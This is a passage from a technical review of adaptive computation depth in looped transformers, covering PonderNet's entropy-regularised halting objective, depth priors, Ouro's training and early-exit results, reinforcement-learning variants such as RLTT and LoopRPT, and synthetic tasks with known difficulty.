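Suppose a token's losses are fixed and training can change only its exit distribution. The probabilities must sum to one, so the minimum of PonderNet's loss, for any prior π, follows from adding a Lagrange multiplier μ for that constraint and setting the derivative for each p to zero:

$$\ell^{(t)} + \beta\left(\ln \frac{p_t}{\pi_t} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

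Solving for p and rescaling gives

$$p_t = \frac{\pi_t \, e^{-\ell^{(t)}/\beta}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \pi_s \, e^{-\ell^{(s)}/\beta}}$$

The objective is convex in p, so this is its only minimum. With a uniform prior and β = 0.1, an iteration whose loss is 0.1 nats lower than another's gets 2.7 times the probability, and one whose loss is 0.23 nats lower gets ten times the probability.

The best exit distribution depends only on how the loss differs between iterations. An unpredictable surname with a loss of 8 at every iteration has the same best exit distribution as a closing bracket with a loss of 0.01 at every iteration. This objective therefore rewards depth for only one of the four meanings of difficulty introduced earlier, the loss that further iterations remove. The halting head acts before the next token is known, so the losses in the formula are best read as averages over the tokens that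 could follow the text so far.

The table shows values calculated from the formula for three invented tokens, with a uniform prior, a cap of four iterations and β = 0.1. The last three columns give the iteration at which the cumulative threshold rule stops each token.

| Token | Losses | Exit distribution | Expected iterations | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.50 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
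| Single gain | 3.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.00, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Steady gain | 3.0, 2.5, 2.3, 2.2 | 0.00, 0.04, 0.26, 0.71 | 3.67 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The flat token gains nothing after its first iteration, so it should stop there, but at q = 0.3 or 0.5 it stops at iteration 2. Its expected loss is 2.5 for any exit distribution, so only the entropy term affects that distribution, and entropy is highest when the four probabilities are equal. The objective would be 2.5 whether the token always stopped at iteration 1 or always ran to the cap, even though running to the cap takes four times the computation in the loop. The entropy term rewards spreading out the exit probabilities but does not penalise computation.

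A higher cap therefore makes the model use more iterations on easy tokens. With a cap of eight, the flat token's expected iterations rise from 2.5 to 4.5, and at q = 0.5 it stops at iteration 4 instead of 2. A training run by Marchenko and colleagues with a cap of eight and β = 0.1 fits this pattern. Iterations 5 to 8 each changed the average loss by about 0.01 nats or less, and the halting head spread its probability evenly over iterations 4 to 8. By the formula, a difference of 0.01 nats changes the relative probability of two iterations by about 10%.

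The threshold can still impose a penalty on computation after training. At q = 0.2 the three tokens stop at iterations 1, 2 and 3, which matches their gains well. But a lower q makes every token stop earlier or at the same point. The steady-gain token now stops before its last iteration, which would have lowered its loss by another 0.1 nats.

The entropy term also acts within each token's exit distribution, whereas collapse concerns differences between tokens. If every token had the flat token's distribution, each would have maximum entropy, yet at q = 0.3 they would all stop at iteration 2. If half the tokens were certain to stop at iteration 1 and the other half at iteration 4, depths would vary widely even though each token's entropy was zero. When the penalty applies to each token separately, variation between tokens has to come from differences in their losses. To address this, Mishra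 and colleagues apply the penalty to the average exit distribution of a training batch, which a later section covers.

### Depth priors as prices

A prior that favours early iterations does set a price. For any prior, the penalty splits into two parts:

$$\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = -\beta H(p) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \left(-\beta \ln \pi_t\right)$$

The second part works like a fee of −β ln π for stopping at iteration t. Under a uniform prior, the fee is the same at every iteration. Moosa and colleagues use an exponential prior, in which each iteration has 1/b times the probability of the one before. The divergence then becomes

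$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = -H(p) + (\ln b)\, \mathbb{E}_p[t] + \text{constant}$$

Each additional expected iteration adds β ln b nats to the loss. With b = 2 and β = 0.1, this penalty is 0.069 nats, so the next iteration gets more probability than the current one only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than 0.069. At b = 1 the penalty is zero and the prior is uniform. PonderNet's geometric prior is in the same family, with b = 1/(1 − λp). Moosa and colleagues apply the penalty to prompt tokens as well as answer tokens, although their prediction loss covers only the answer. Extra iterations on the prompt also take computation.

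Mishra and colleagues compare uniform, geometric and Poisson priors with a cap of four iterations. The table below adds the "early" prior from the first section. It lists the penalty for moving to iterations 2, 3 and 4 at β = 0.1, then the stopping points the formula implies for the flat and steady-gain tokens at q = 0.3 and q = 0.5.

| Prior | Probabilities | Mean | Price of iterations 2, 3, 4 | Flat token stops at | Steady-gain token stops at |
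|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.50 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Geometric | 0.395, 0.276, 0.193, 0.135 | 2.07 | 0.036, 0.036, 0.036 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| Poisson | 0.315, 0.331, 0.232, 0.122 | 2.16 | −0.005, 0.036, 0.064 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| Early | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.88 | 0.069, 0.069, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

When a token's loss is the same at every iteration, its best exit distribution is the prior. Under the early prior, the flat token therefore stops at iteration 1 even with q = 0.5. The fourth iteration carries no extra penalty here because the prior assigns all the remaining probability to it, which makes it as likely as the third. Rescaling the first four terms of the geometric series instead gives each extra iteration the same penalty, as in the geometric row. The Poisson prior makes the second iteration slightly more likely than the first, and the penalty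 increases with each further iteration.

Zhu and colleagues defend the uniform prior because it favours no particular depth, and they want stopping decisions to depend on the input rather than on a general preference for less computation. They also compared it with geometric priors in a model with 776 million weights and a cap of four iterations, trained on 20 billion tokens. The uniform prior gave the lowest training loss, and the gap widened as the geometric prior favoured early iterations more strongly. Training loss is an imperfect basis for this comparison, because a prior that moves weight to early iterations can raise the exit-weighted loss even if no single prediction gets worse. They also found that models trained with a uniform prior were more accurate for the same average number of iterations, which is more relevant evidence.

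Banino and colleagues give other reasons for using the geometric prior. They consider minimising the number of iterations a poor goal. In their view, matching a prior encourages the model to try different stopping points and may help its iterations generalise, while still discouraging it from running longer than is likely under the prior. The penalty is also in nats, like the prediction loss, whereas ACT's ponder cost adds a count of updates to a loss. They regard the prior's parameter as easy to set because 1/λp is the expected number of iterations, but this is true only when the cap on iterations is high. The geometric prior in the table has λp = 0.3, which would give a mean of 3.3 without a cap, but the cut-off at four iterations lowers it to 2.07. Mishra and colleagues chose the parameters of both their geometric and Poisson priors to put the mean near two iterations.

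The entropy term still rewards spread when the prior favours early stopping. Under the geometric prior in the table, a token that always stops at iteration 1 incurs a penalty of 0.093 nats at β = 0.1, although it uses the least computation possible. Raising β increases both the penalty per iteration and the reward for spread. Changing the penalty per iteration alone requires changing b.

### Small and large β

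The next table shows the steady-gain token under a uniform prior for different values of β. The expected loss is the average of the token's four losses, weighted by the exit probabilities.

| β | Exit distribution | Expected iterations | Expected loss | Stop at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.20 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.12, 0.88 | 3.88 | 2.21 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.04, 0.26, 0.71 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 4 |
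| 0.5 | 0.08, 0.21, 0.32, 0.39 | 3.02 | 2.36 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.15, 0.24, 0.29, 0.32 | 2.79 | 2.42 | 3 |

Realised depth can become almost constant across tokens when β is very small or very large. As β shrinks, each token's exit probability concentrates on its best iteration. If extra iterations nearly always help a little, the best iteration is the last one allowed for nearly every token. As β grows, every token's exit distribution approaches the prior and stops reflecting which tokens gain from depth.

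At β = 0.01, a difference of 0.05 nats makes one iteration about 150 times as likely as another. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. It trained a PonderNet-style model on binary addition with an entropy weight of 0.01. The model's halting distribution often became nearly deterministic, and the outcome depended on the order of the training data.

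The strength of a geometric prior also depends on β. Wu and colleagues use a cap of eight iterations and a prior in which each iteration is three quarters as likely as the one before. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.003 nats per iteration, or 0.02 nats for all seven iterations after the first. The gains given in the first section for their smallest model are far larger, at 0.34 nats for the middle fifth of tokens and 0.12 for the highest-loss fifth. The penalty is therefore too small to make either group stop early, and the expected number of iterations did rise during training to well above the prior's mean of about three. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the seven iterations is 0.20 nats, which lies between the two gains, so it is large enough to matter for some tokens but not for others.

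The formula also suggests why a larger β helps a model recover from collapse onto iteration 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the three later iterations have had little training and each predict 0.5 nats worse than the first. The table compares the resulting probability of stopping at iteration 1 with what Marchenko and colleagues measured in four runs without warm-up.

| β | Calculated, with a 0.5-nat gap | Highest measured | Measured after 5,000 to 6,000 steps |
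|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Still 1.00 when the run ended at step 2,267 |
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

In the calculation, the later iterations together keep about 0.01% of the training weight at β = 0.05, 2% at 0.10, 10% at 0.15 and 52% at 0.50. They can still improve and regain probability with 2% of the weight, but they hardly train with 0.01%. The runs at 0.10 and 0.15 had recovered by about step 1,000. The last column also moves towards 0.25, the uniform prior's value, as β rises. After 2,000 steps, however, the run at β = 0.50 had a loss of 2.59, about 0.2 nats higher than the others.

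Whether a model collapses depends on warm-up as well as β. With warm-up, the run at β = 0.15 never came close to collapse. The run at β = 0.05 stayed near 0.9 on iteration 1 for about 500 steps and had recovered by about step 1,500.

### When the exit distribution changes the losses

The formula treats the losses as given, but in training they depend on the exit distribution. The entropy term can therefore change what the iterations compute as well as where tokens stop. In one clear case, Mishra and colleagues trained a 160-million-weight model with β fixed at 0.1, and the first iteration did all the language modelling while the other three passed its state on almost unchanged.

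The objective can favour a model whose later iterations change nothing. The four losses are then equal, so a uniform exit distribution on every token gives maximum entropy, and the full entropy reward of 0.139 nats, without raising the expected loss. The steady-gain token's objective is 2.165 at its best exit distribution. A model with a loss of 2.30 at every iteration has a slightly lower objective, 2.161, although its loss at the cap is 0.1 nats higher.

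Mishra and colleagues then trained the model on 500 million tokens with β at zero before raising β to 0.1, but the model collapsed again as soon as the penalty began. They avoided the collapse by raising β much more slowly, to 0.05 over 20 billion tokens. Zhu and colleagues instead lowered β during Ouro's training, partly to reduce the conflict between the penalty and the prediction loss.

Later iterations can still be useful when β is constant. Marchenko and colleagues kept it at 0.15 throughout, and their finished model solved 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, after one iteration and 83% after four. Compared with Mishra and colleagues' model, theirs was about nine times as large, was trained on about fifteen times as much text, and kept Ouro's normalisation between iterations, which Mishra and colleagues had removed. Any of these differences could explain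 the contrast.

The exit distribution can also ruin a single iteration. When Marchenko and colleagues converted an ordinary pretrained model into a looped one with three iterations, one run's halting head stopped using the second iteration, and its loss rose to about 10 nats. At such a loss the formula gives the iteration essentially no probability, so the entropy term can't bring it back. Their remedy is to mix a small equal weight ε into the prediction loss:

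$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1 - \varepsilon)\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \, \ell^{(t)} + \frac{\varepsilon}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell^{(t)}$$

With ε = 0.05 and three iterations, each iteration keeps at least 1.7% of the training weight, and the second iteration's loss stayed low. The penalty and the exit rule still use the original exit distribution. A halting head can then give an iteration almost no exit probability, and the iteration still gets trained.

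The choice of prior also has two effects. A geometric prior penalises additional iterations more and gives more training weight to the early ones, which can improve their predictions and leave less for later iterations to improve. Zhu and colleagues consider this weighting a drawback because it weakens the training of deep iterations, which Ouro needs at full depth. Better early predictions are an advantage, however, for a model meant to stop after two or three iterations.

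## Evidence from one large training run: Ouro

Ouro is the largest test so far of the entropy-regularised objective. Zhu and colleagues used this objective to train two looped models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, on 7.7 trillion tokens of text. They claim on the project's website that the trained models can stop after a few iterations on simple inputs and use more on complex problems.

Both models do well for their size. The smaller one scored 78.9% on GSM8K and 67.4% on MMLU, while Qwen3-4B, an ordinary transformer with nearly three times as many weights, scored 72.9% and 73.2%. These scores are evidence for looping but not for learned depth, because every token went through all four iterations. At equal depth, however, looping reduces quality. In smaller runs on 20 billion tokens, a looped model with about 1.3 billion weights and four iterations averaged 2.5 percentage points less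 than an ordinary transformer that applied the same number of layers to each token but had separate weights for each layer.

### From eight iterations to four

The first 3 trillion tokens of training used 24 layers, a cap of eight iterations and β = 0.1. The loss spiked and the gradients oscillated. Zhu and colleagues suspected that small disturbances grow as gradients pass back through many iterations, so they cut the cap to four for the remaining 4.7 trillion tokens. They also lowered β to 0.05 and raised the batch size from 4 to 8 million tokens.

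The run then split in two. The 1.4B model kept its 24 layers, and for the 2.6B model the researchers duplicated the layers to make 48. The larger model passes each token through 4 × 48 = 192 layers, the same number as the unstable set-up (8 × 24). Since it trained stably, the number of layers per token can't be the whole explanation for the earlier instability. It is unclear from this run which of the three changes mattered most.

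The lower cap and lower β made the entropy term much weaker. The largest possible entropy reward per token fell from 0.1 × ln 8 = 0.208 nats to 0.05 × ln 4 = 0.069. By the formula in the previous section, an advantage of 0.1 nats now makes one iteration 7.4 times as likely as another, up from 2.7. Zhu and colleagues partly intended this, as they wanted the model to be freer to depart from the uniform prior. Starting with the higher β may also have protected the run from early collapse. When Marchenko and colleagues trained without warm-up, only their run at β = 0.05 stayed stuck on iteration 1.

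For a model with a cap of four iterations, Zhu and colleagues report exit probabilities, averaged over MMLU, of 0.0004, 0.086, 0.379 and 0.535. The mean is 3.45 iterations, close to the 3.41 and 3.50 that Wu and colleagues later measured in the released models. The averaged distribution has not collapsed onto one iteration, although the first is almost unused. But it doesn't show whether depth varies between tokens. If every token had exactly this distribution, all of them would run for all four iterations at q = 0.5.

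The objective also had a side effect in models that were too small. With caps of four and eight, their loss at early iterations sometimes rose as they trained on more data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a model lets its early predictions get worse so that the halting head can shift weight to later, better ones. A worse early prediction can't help by itself, however. At the best exit distribution, the objective for a token equals

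$$-\beta \ln \sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\ell^{(t)}/\beta}$$

which goes up whenever any of the losses goes up. The explanation therefore works only if giving up on early predictions frees capacity that improves the later ones. That trade makes sense for a model that runs to the cap, but it damages the predictions that early stopping relies on.

### Uniform and geometric priors

Zhu and colleagues chose a uniform prior based on the comparison of 776-million-weight models described in the previous section. They tried nine geometric priors, with λp from 0.1 to 0.9, repeated each condition with several random starts, and kept everything else the same. Late in training, the geometric runs oscillated more than the uniform runs, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of premature collapse onto early iterations.

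The strongest of these priors, λp = 0.9, gives each iteration a tenth of the probability of the one before, leaving about 0.1% for the fourth. A model that followed this prior would hardly train its fourth iteration, so it is unsurprising that the strongest geometric priors did worst on training loss.

The comparison is about which depths to favour. Every run in it had a KL penalty, and therefore an entropy reward, because none set β to zero. Zhu and colleagues also give no figures for their finding that the uniform prior was more accurate at equal average depth.

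### A second training stage for the halting head

After joint training, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the halting head, this time on explicit labels. They took the drop in each token's loss at the latest iteration, one of the measures of difficulty from the first section, and converted it into a label between 0 and 1:

$$I^{(t)} = \max\left(0,\ \ell^{(t-1)} - \ell^{(t)}\right), \qquad w^{(t)} = \sigma\left(50\,(I^{(t)} - 0.005)\right)$$

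Here σ is the logistic function, 50 is the slope and 0.005 nats is the threshold. A label near 1 means "continue" and a label near 0 means "stop". The training loss is the cross-entropy between this label and the head's probability of continuing, 1 − λ:

$$L^{(t)} = -\,w^{(t)} \ln\left(1 - \lambda^{(t)}\right) - \left(1 - w^{(t)}\right) \ln \lambda^{(t)}$$

This loss is lowest when the head's probability of continuing equals the label, or the average label across cases the head can't distinguish. The table gives values calculated from the published formula.

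| Loss removed by the latest iteration (nats) | Label for continuing | Best stopping probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An improvement of 0.1 nats gives a label of 0.99, which strongly favours continuing, but no improvement gives 0.44, which only slightly favours stopping. The label for zero improvement depends only on the product of slope and threshold, here 0.25. Lowering that label to 0.05 would require raising the slope to about 590 or the threshold to about 0.06 nats.

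A head that fits these labels perfectly is therefore slow to stop. Suppose a token gains nothing after its first iteration. Iteration 1 has no label because there is no earlier loss to compare it with, so assume its stopping probability is close to zero, in line with the MMLU average. The stopping probability at iterations 2 and 3 is 0.56. The running total of exit probability after each of the four iterations is then about 0, 0.56, 0.81 and 1. With q = 0.5 the token stops at iteration 2, and with q = 0.9 it runs all four iterations.

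The labels also depend on how much the latest iteration reduced the loss, not on how much the next one would. If iteration 2 removes 0.1 nats and later iterations remove nothing, the head learns to continue after iteration 2, because iteration 3's lack of improvement affects the labels only after iteration 3 has run. The running total of exit probability is 0, 0.01, 0.57 and 1, so the token stops at iteration 3 with q = 0.5 and at iteration 4 with q = 0.6. The head could in principle learn to predict that the next iteration won't help, but these labels don't train it to.

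Counting rises in loss as zero adds a further bias towards continuing. Suppose an iteration lowers the loss by 0.05 nats for one possible next word and raises it by 0.05 for another, equally likely word. The expected gain is zero, but the labels are 0.90 and 0.44, so the head learns to continue with probability 0.67. Choosing a low threshold q can partly correct this by stopping tokens even when the probability of continuing is above 0.5. It can't correct the difference in how the head treats a token that gains nothing and one whose gains and losses cancel out.

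Despite these flaws, the second stage gives the head a target that depends only on the losses, whereas the entropy-regularised objective also rewards spreading the exit distribution. The flat token from the previous section therefore gets a stopping probability as high as the labels allow.

### Accuracy after each iteration

Zhu and colleagues ran each model with one to eight iterations, using the same number for every token. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU for the base models and on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science and maths problems, for the Ouro-Thinking models. The Ouro-Thinking models had further training on worked solutions. One row gives results for the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

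| Model and benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 2.6B, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| 1.4B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |
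| 2.6B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 24.3 |

Most of the benefit comes from the second iteration. On MMLU, the fourth iteration adds only 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. A fixed depth of three would therefore save a quarter of the iterations with little loss in score, and it would not need a halting head. Learned depth is worthwhile only if it does better than this fixed depth.

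The Thinking models almost fail at one iteration. They have to write long solutions, in which one wrong token can spoil everything after it, while MMLU scores come from comparing the probabilities of a few answer options. A small loss of quality per token could therefore harm generated text much more than MMLU scores, and exit results from MMLU may not apply to generated text.

Accuracy generally falls past the trained depth. The decline is mild for the base models but severe for the 2.6B-Thinking model, which loses nearly half its OlympiadBench score between iterations 4 and 8. This family of models used eight iterations for the first 3 trillion tokens of training, but any ability to use that depth was at least partly lost in the later stages. A halting head in a model like this therefore can't simply give harder problems more iterations than the cap used in later training.

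Gains on MMLU also differ greatly by subject. Between one iteration and four, accuracy rose from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics and from 24% to 58% in formal logic. It rose only from 36% to 39% in global facts, and from 24% to 26% in moral scenarios, where it stayed close to what guessing would give. Zhu and colleagues conclude that looping helps a model combine knowledge more than store it. Their synthetic tests support this. Looped and ordinary models of the same size both memorised about two bits of facts per weight, but the looped models did better at modular arithmetic and at questions that chain several facts.

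Huginn's exit rule, described in the first section, let the model run longer on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. If Huginn resembles Ouro here, the extra computation could do little good, though the two models differ in design and training.

In 19 of the 57 subjects, accuracy was lower after iteration 4 than after iteration 3. Many of these drops are small and some subjects have few questions, so chance may explain many of them. If some are real, stopping early could improve accuracy as well as save computation.

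### Early exit on MMLU

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the halting head chooses good stopping points by varying the threshold q and plotting MMLU accuracy against the average exit iteration. They compared the head after joint training alone, the head after the second stage, fixed depths, and a post-hoc rule that stops once the hidden state moves less than a set distance between iterations.

The next table compares their results with a simple alternative, which runs a random half of the questions for two iterations and the other half for three. This would also average 2.5 iterations, and its expected accuracy is the mean of the two fixed-depth scores.

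| Exit rule | Average iterations | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth | 2 | 60.4 |
| Random half at 2, half at 3 (calculated) | 2.5 | 63.6 |
| Halting head, joint training only | 2.5 | about 64 |
| Halting head, with second stage | 2.5 | about 66 |
| Fixed depth | 3 | 66.7 |
| Fixed depth | 4 | 67.5 |

With the second stage, the halting head scores about 2.4 points higher than the random mixture, so it must be stopping more often where another iteration would not change the answer. It nearly matches the accuracy of a fixed depth of three while using half an iteration less on average.

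The result for the entropy-regularised objective alone is much weaker. At an average of 2.5 iterations, the jointly trained head leads the random mixture by about 0.4 points, which is too small to mean much when the reported accuracy is approximate. Zhu and colleagues write that this head substantially outperforms fixed depth, and it may do better at other averages. But at 2.5 iterations, the only average for which they give figures for both heads, nearly all the advantage comes from the second stage.

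The hidden-state rule, which needs no training, came within one to two points of the second-stage head when the model averaged between two and three iterations. The jointly trained head, produced by the entropy-regularised objective, was two to three points behind the second-stage head at most settings. On these figures, the simple rule was at least as good as the jointly trained head. Popescu and colleagues later tested the released models on six benchmarks and found the learned head competitive with simple rules but not consistently better.

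*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* points out that the Ouro paper does not settle whether the model should choose one depth per token or one per example, and the two would give different averages. The horizontal axis counts exit iterations, not time. A later section covers measured resource use, including Ouro's method of sharing the key-value cache between iterations.

MMLU accuracy can't show whether individual tokens get the right depth, either. Zhu and colleagues did not report how exit depth relates to the reduction in each token's loss from further iterations, which the second-stage labels measure. They also did not train a model of this size without the entropy term. All the exit rules they compared used predictions from the same entropy-regularised training, so the results can't show whether fixed, equal loss weights would have produced predictions just as suitable for early stopping.

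### Reinforcement learning

The Ouro-Thinking models come from fine-tuning on about 8.3 million examples, mostly in mathematics and code. Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve them with reinforcement learning but found no significant gain. In this training, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes the tokens of correct solutions more probable.

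Variable depth was part of the difficulty. Fast text-generation software is built to run the same sequence of operations for every token, so Zhu and colleagues first generated text at all four iterations and worked out afterwards where each token would have stopped. They then trained on the losses up to that point. But the fourth iteration had chosen the tokens, while the update trained earlier iterations. In a second attempt they used four iterations throughout. Training went smoothly, but the models didn't improve, perhaps because they had little left to gain after so much fine-tuning. The models still used fewer iterations at inference when that was beneficial, and Zhu and colleagues could not explain why.

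Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, blame the way the reward is applied to the model's iterations. The standard method, GRPO, compares the rewards of several solutions to the same problem and directly adjusts only the last iteration's predictions. Their method, RLTT, adjusts every iteration's predictions, weighted by Ouro's exit probabilities. Across five maths benchmarks, the 1.4B-Thinking model averaged 39.6% before training with either method, 41.7% after GRPO and 46.0% after RLTT.

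These scores come from tests that allowed at most 3,072 tokens per answer, which favours a model that writes shorter solutions, as RLTT's did. In *Beyond the Last Loop*, Zhang (2026) ran the released RLTT code on other training problems and allowed 16,384 tokens per answer. RLTT had raised the 2024 AIME score from 16.7% to 26.7% in the original tests, but it lowered the score from 45.4% to 32.5% in Zhang's. Zhang's own method adds a training target that exaggerates the difference between the first and last iterations' predictions. It averaged 64.2% over five benchmarks, against 62.3% for GRPO and 61.2% for the starting model, in a single run of each method. The models in both papers generate every token at full depth, so neither paper tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model when to stop iterating.

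*LoopRPT*, released in March 2026, does train stopping. It applies reinforcement to ordinary next-token prediction on OMNI-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, starting from Ouro's base models. The method has four main parts:

1. The teacher that selects hard tokens, mentioned in the first section, has weights that are a slowly moving average of the model's own.
2. For each selected token, the model runs its iterations several times with random noise added to the hidden states, which produces different sequences of states to compare.
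3. Each iteration receives a reward based on its prediction relative to the teacher's, minus a penalty for taking more time.
4. An entropy bonus keeps the exit distribution from becoming too narrow.

Unlike a uniform prior, the time penalty discourages each additional iteration. In the 1.4B model, LoopRPT reached 55.9% next-token accuracy with an average of 2.79 iterations. Without the time penalty, accuracy was 55.8% and the average was 3.19, so the penalty cut 0.4 iterations without reducing accuracy. The effect of the entropy bonus is less clear, because the test that removed it also removed a second loss that shapes the hidden states. Without both, the average rose to 3.24 and accuracy fell to 55.2%.

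Depth varied slightly with difficulty under LoopRPT. Tokens in the hard group averaged 3.07 iterations, which implies an average of about 2.65 for the easy and medium groups combined. LoopRPT also improved predictions at every iteration, most of all at the first two on hard tokens. Part of the reduction in computation therefore comes from better early predictions, which would also help a model with fixed depth, rather than from allocating iterations by difficulty.

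A control run used ordinary next-token training on the same data, to separate the effect of LoopRPT from the effect of extra training. On hard tokens, the 2.6B model scored 34.4% at the start, 35.2% after the control run and 37.2% after LoopRPT. The 1.4B model scored 33.9%, 34.3% and 34.8%, so LoopRPT's advantage over the control was 0.5 points, compared with 2.0 points for the larger model.

The gains on whole problems are harder to judge. LoopRPT raised the 1.4B model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 20.6% to 37.0%, but Zhu and colleagues measured 82.4% for the original model under their own test conditions. On GSM8K, the score rose from 78.2% to 78.9%, which is the score Zhu and colleagues report without LoopRPT. The comparison with GRPO is also doubtful. In the LoopRPT experiments, GRPO reduced the 1.4B model's GSM8K score to 4.2%, whereas Zhu and colleagues, Williams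 and Tureci, and Zhang all trained Ouro-Thinking models with GRPO without such a breakdown. The starting model or the training set-up may explain the difference, so the failed run is weak evidence about GRPO on looped models in general.

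## Evidence from synthetic tasks with known difficulty

Synthetic tasks can directly test whether a model runs each token for the right number of iterations, which Ouro's benchmark scores don't show. Researchers know how many operations each problem requires, so they can plot the model's depth against that number. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed several of the tasks in this section to test computation inside the layers, so the model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. If it wrote them out, a ten-operation problem would become ten one-operation problems, and no single token would need much depth.

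### A worked expression

In MANO, the arithmetic task from the first section, each operator comes before its two operands and all results are modulo 23. An example with three operations is

$$+ \;\times\; 6 \;\; 9 \;-\; 4 \;\; 17$$

which means (6 × 9) + (4 − 17). The product is 54, or 8 modulo 23. The difference is −13, or 10 modulo 23. The answer is 8 + 10 = 18. The input contains no multiplication table, so the model must have learned the individual results in training, and it has to combine three of them before it outputs its one answer token.

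The number of operations is an imperfect measure of the depth a problem needs. The product and the difference above do not depend on each other, so a model could compute both at once and finish in two steps. The expression − + × 6 9 4 17 means ((6 × 9) + 4) − 17. It also has three operations and gives 18, but each operation depends on the previous result, so it takes three steps. The main comparisons below group expressions only by their number of operations.

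The length of the input also reveals the difficulty, because an expression with L operations always has 2L + 1 symbols. Zhu and colleagues included special tokens for the length in their version of MANO. Even without them, as in the version Popescu and colleagues used, a model that keeps track of position can infer the number of operations. A halting head could therefore allow more computation for longer expressions without following the arithmetic.

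### Depth and problem size

Moosa and colleagues tested both of the halting methods described earlier, deciding before the loop and deciding after every iteration. Their models, which they call ANIRA, have between 5 and 14 million weights, and nothing in training labels a problem as easy or hard. Besides MANO, they used four tasks:

- **BREVO:** The input lists which nodes of a graph depend on which others. The model must output everything a given node depends on, in the right order.
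- **DEPO:** The input describes a ring of nodes in shuffled order. The model must name the node that lies k steps after a given one.
- **CLRS-Text:** The model must give the results of textbook algorithms, such as sorting a list or finding a shortest path.
- **LANO:** The model predicts the next symbol in strings generated by an artificial grammar.

Every model's loss included a KL penalty towards the exponential prior from the theory section. This penalty adds β ln b to the loss for each further expected iteration. The table gives the settings and the resulting value of β ln b.

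| Task | Measure of difficulty | Cap | β | b | Price per iteration (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANO | Operations, 3 to 16 | 14 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.022 |
| BREVO | Nodes, 3 to 30 | 6 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.069 |
| DEPO | Steps, up to 4 | 6 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.069 |
| CLRS-Text | Input size | 6 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.007 |
| LANO | Varies by token | 6 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

On MANO, BREVO, DEPO and CLRS-Text, both kinds of model used more iterations on larger problems. On MANO and BREVO, the online model, which decides after every iteration, used fewer iterations than the early model for similar accuracy, as expected if early decisions tend to overestimate the depth needed. Moosa and colleagues tuned the settings for the early model and reused them for the online one, which slightly favoured the early model in this comparison.

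On MANO and BREVO, the models learned small problems before large ones. While accuracy was rising, the number of iterations rose too, often almost to the cap. Once the models could solve the problems, they used fewer iterations without losing accuracy. The objective explains this order. An iteration that removes half a nat of loss easily outweighs a penalty of 0.02 or 0.07 nats, but when the loss is close to zero at several depths, the penalty favours the smallest. Measurements taken halfway through training could therefore show almost every problem running near the cap, which would look like collapse.

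### Depth within a string

LANO has no single measure of difficulty because some positions in a string are harder than others. The symbols so far may fit many grammatical structures at one position and only a few at another. Moosa and colleagues ran a parser, a program that works out these structures, on strings the models had generated, and compared its workload at each token with the token's expected number of iterations. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when the tokens fall in the same order on both measures and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

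| Parser measure at each token | Early model | Online model |
|---|---|---|
| Partial structures under consideration (parse-space expansion) | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Additions performed | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Multiplications performed | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Completed structures ending here (parse convergence) | −0.26 | −0.11 |

The signs are as expected, with more depth where the parser has more to do and less where structures have just been completed. Because b is 1 on this task, the prior is uniform and the penalty is just the entropy term. The result therefore shows that depth can vary from token to token under an objective like Ouro's, which does not penalise extra computation.

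The correlations may overstate how closely depth follows difficulty. The parser's counts cover every possible starting point in the string so far, so they tend to grow with position, and the published correlations do not adjust for this. A model that simply ran longer towards the end of each string would also show positive correlations.

### What the halting decision follows

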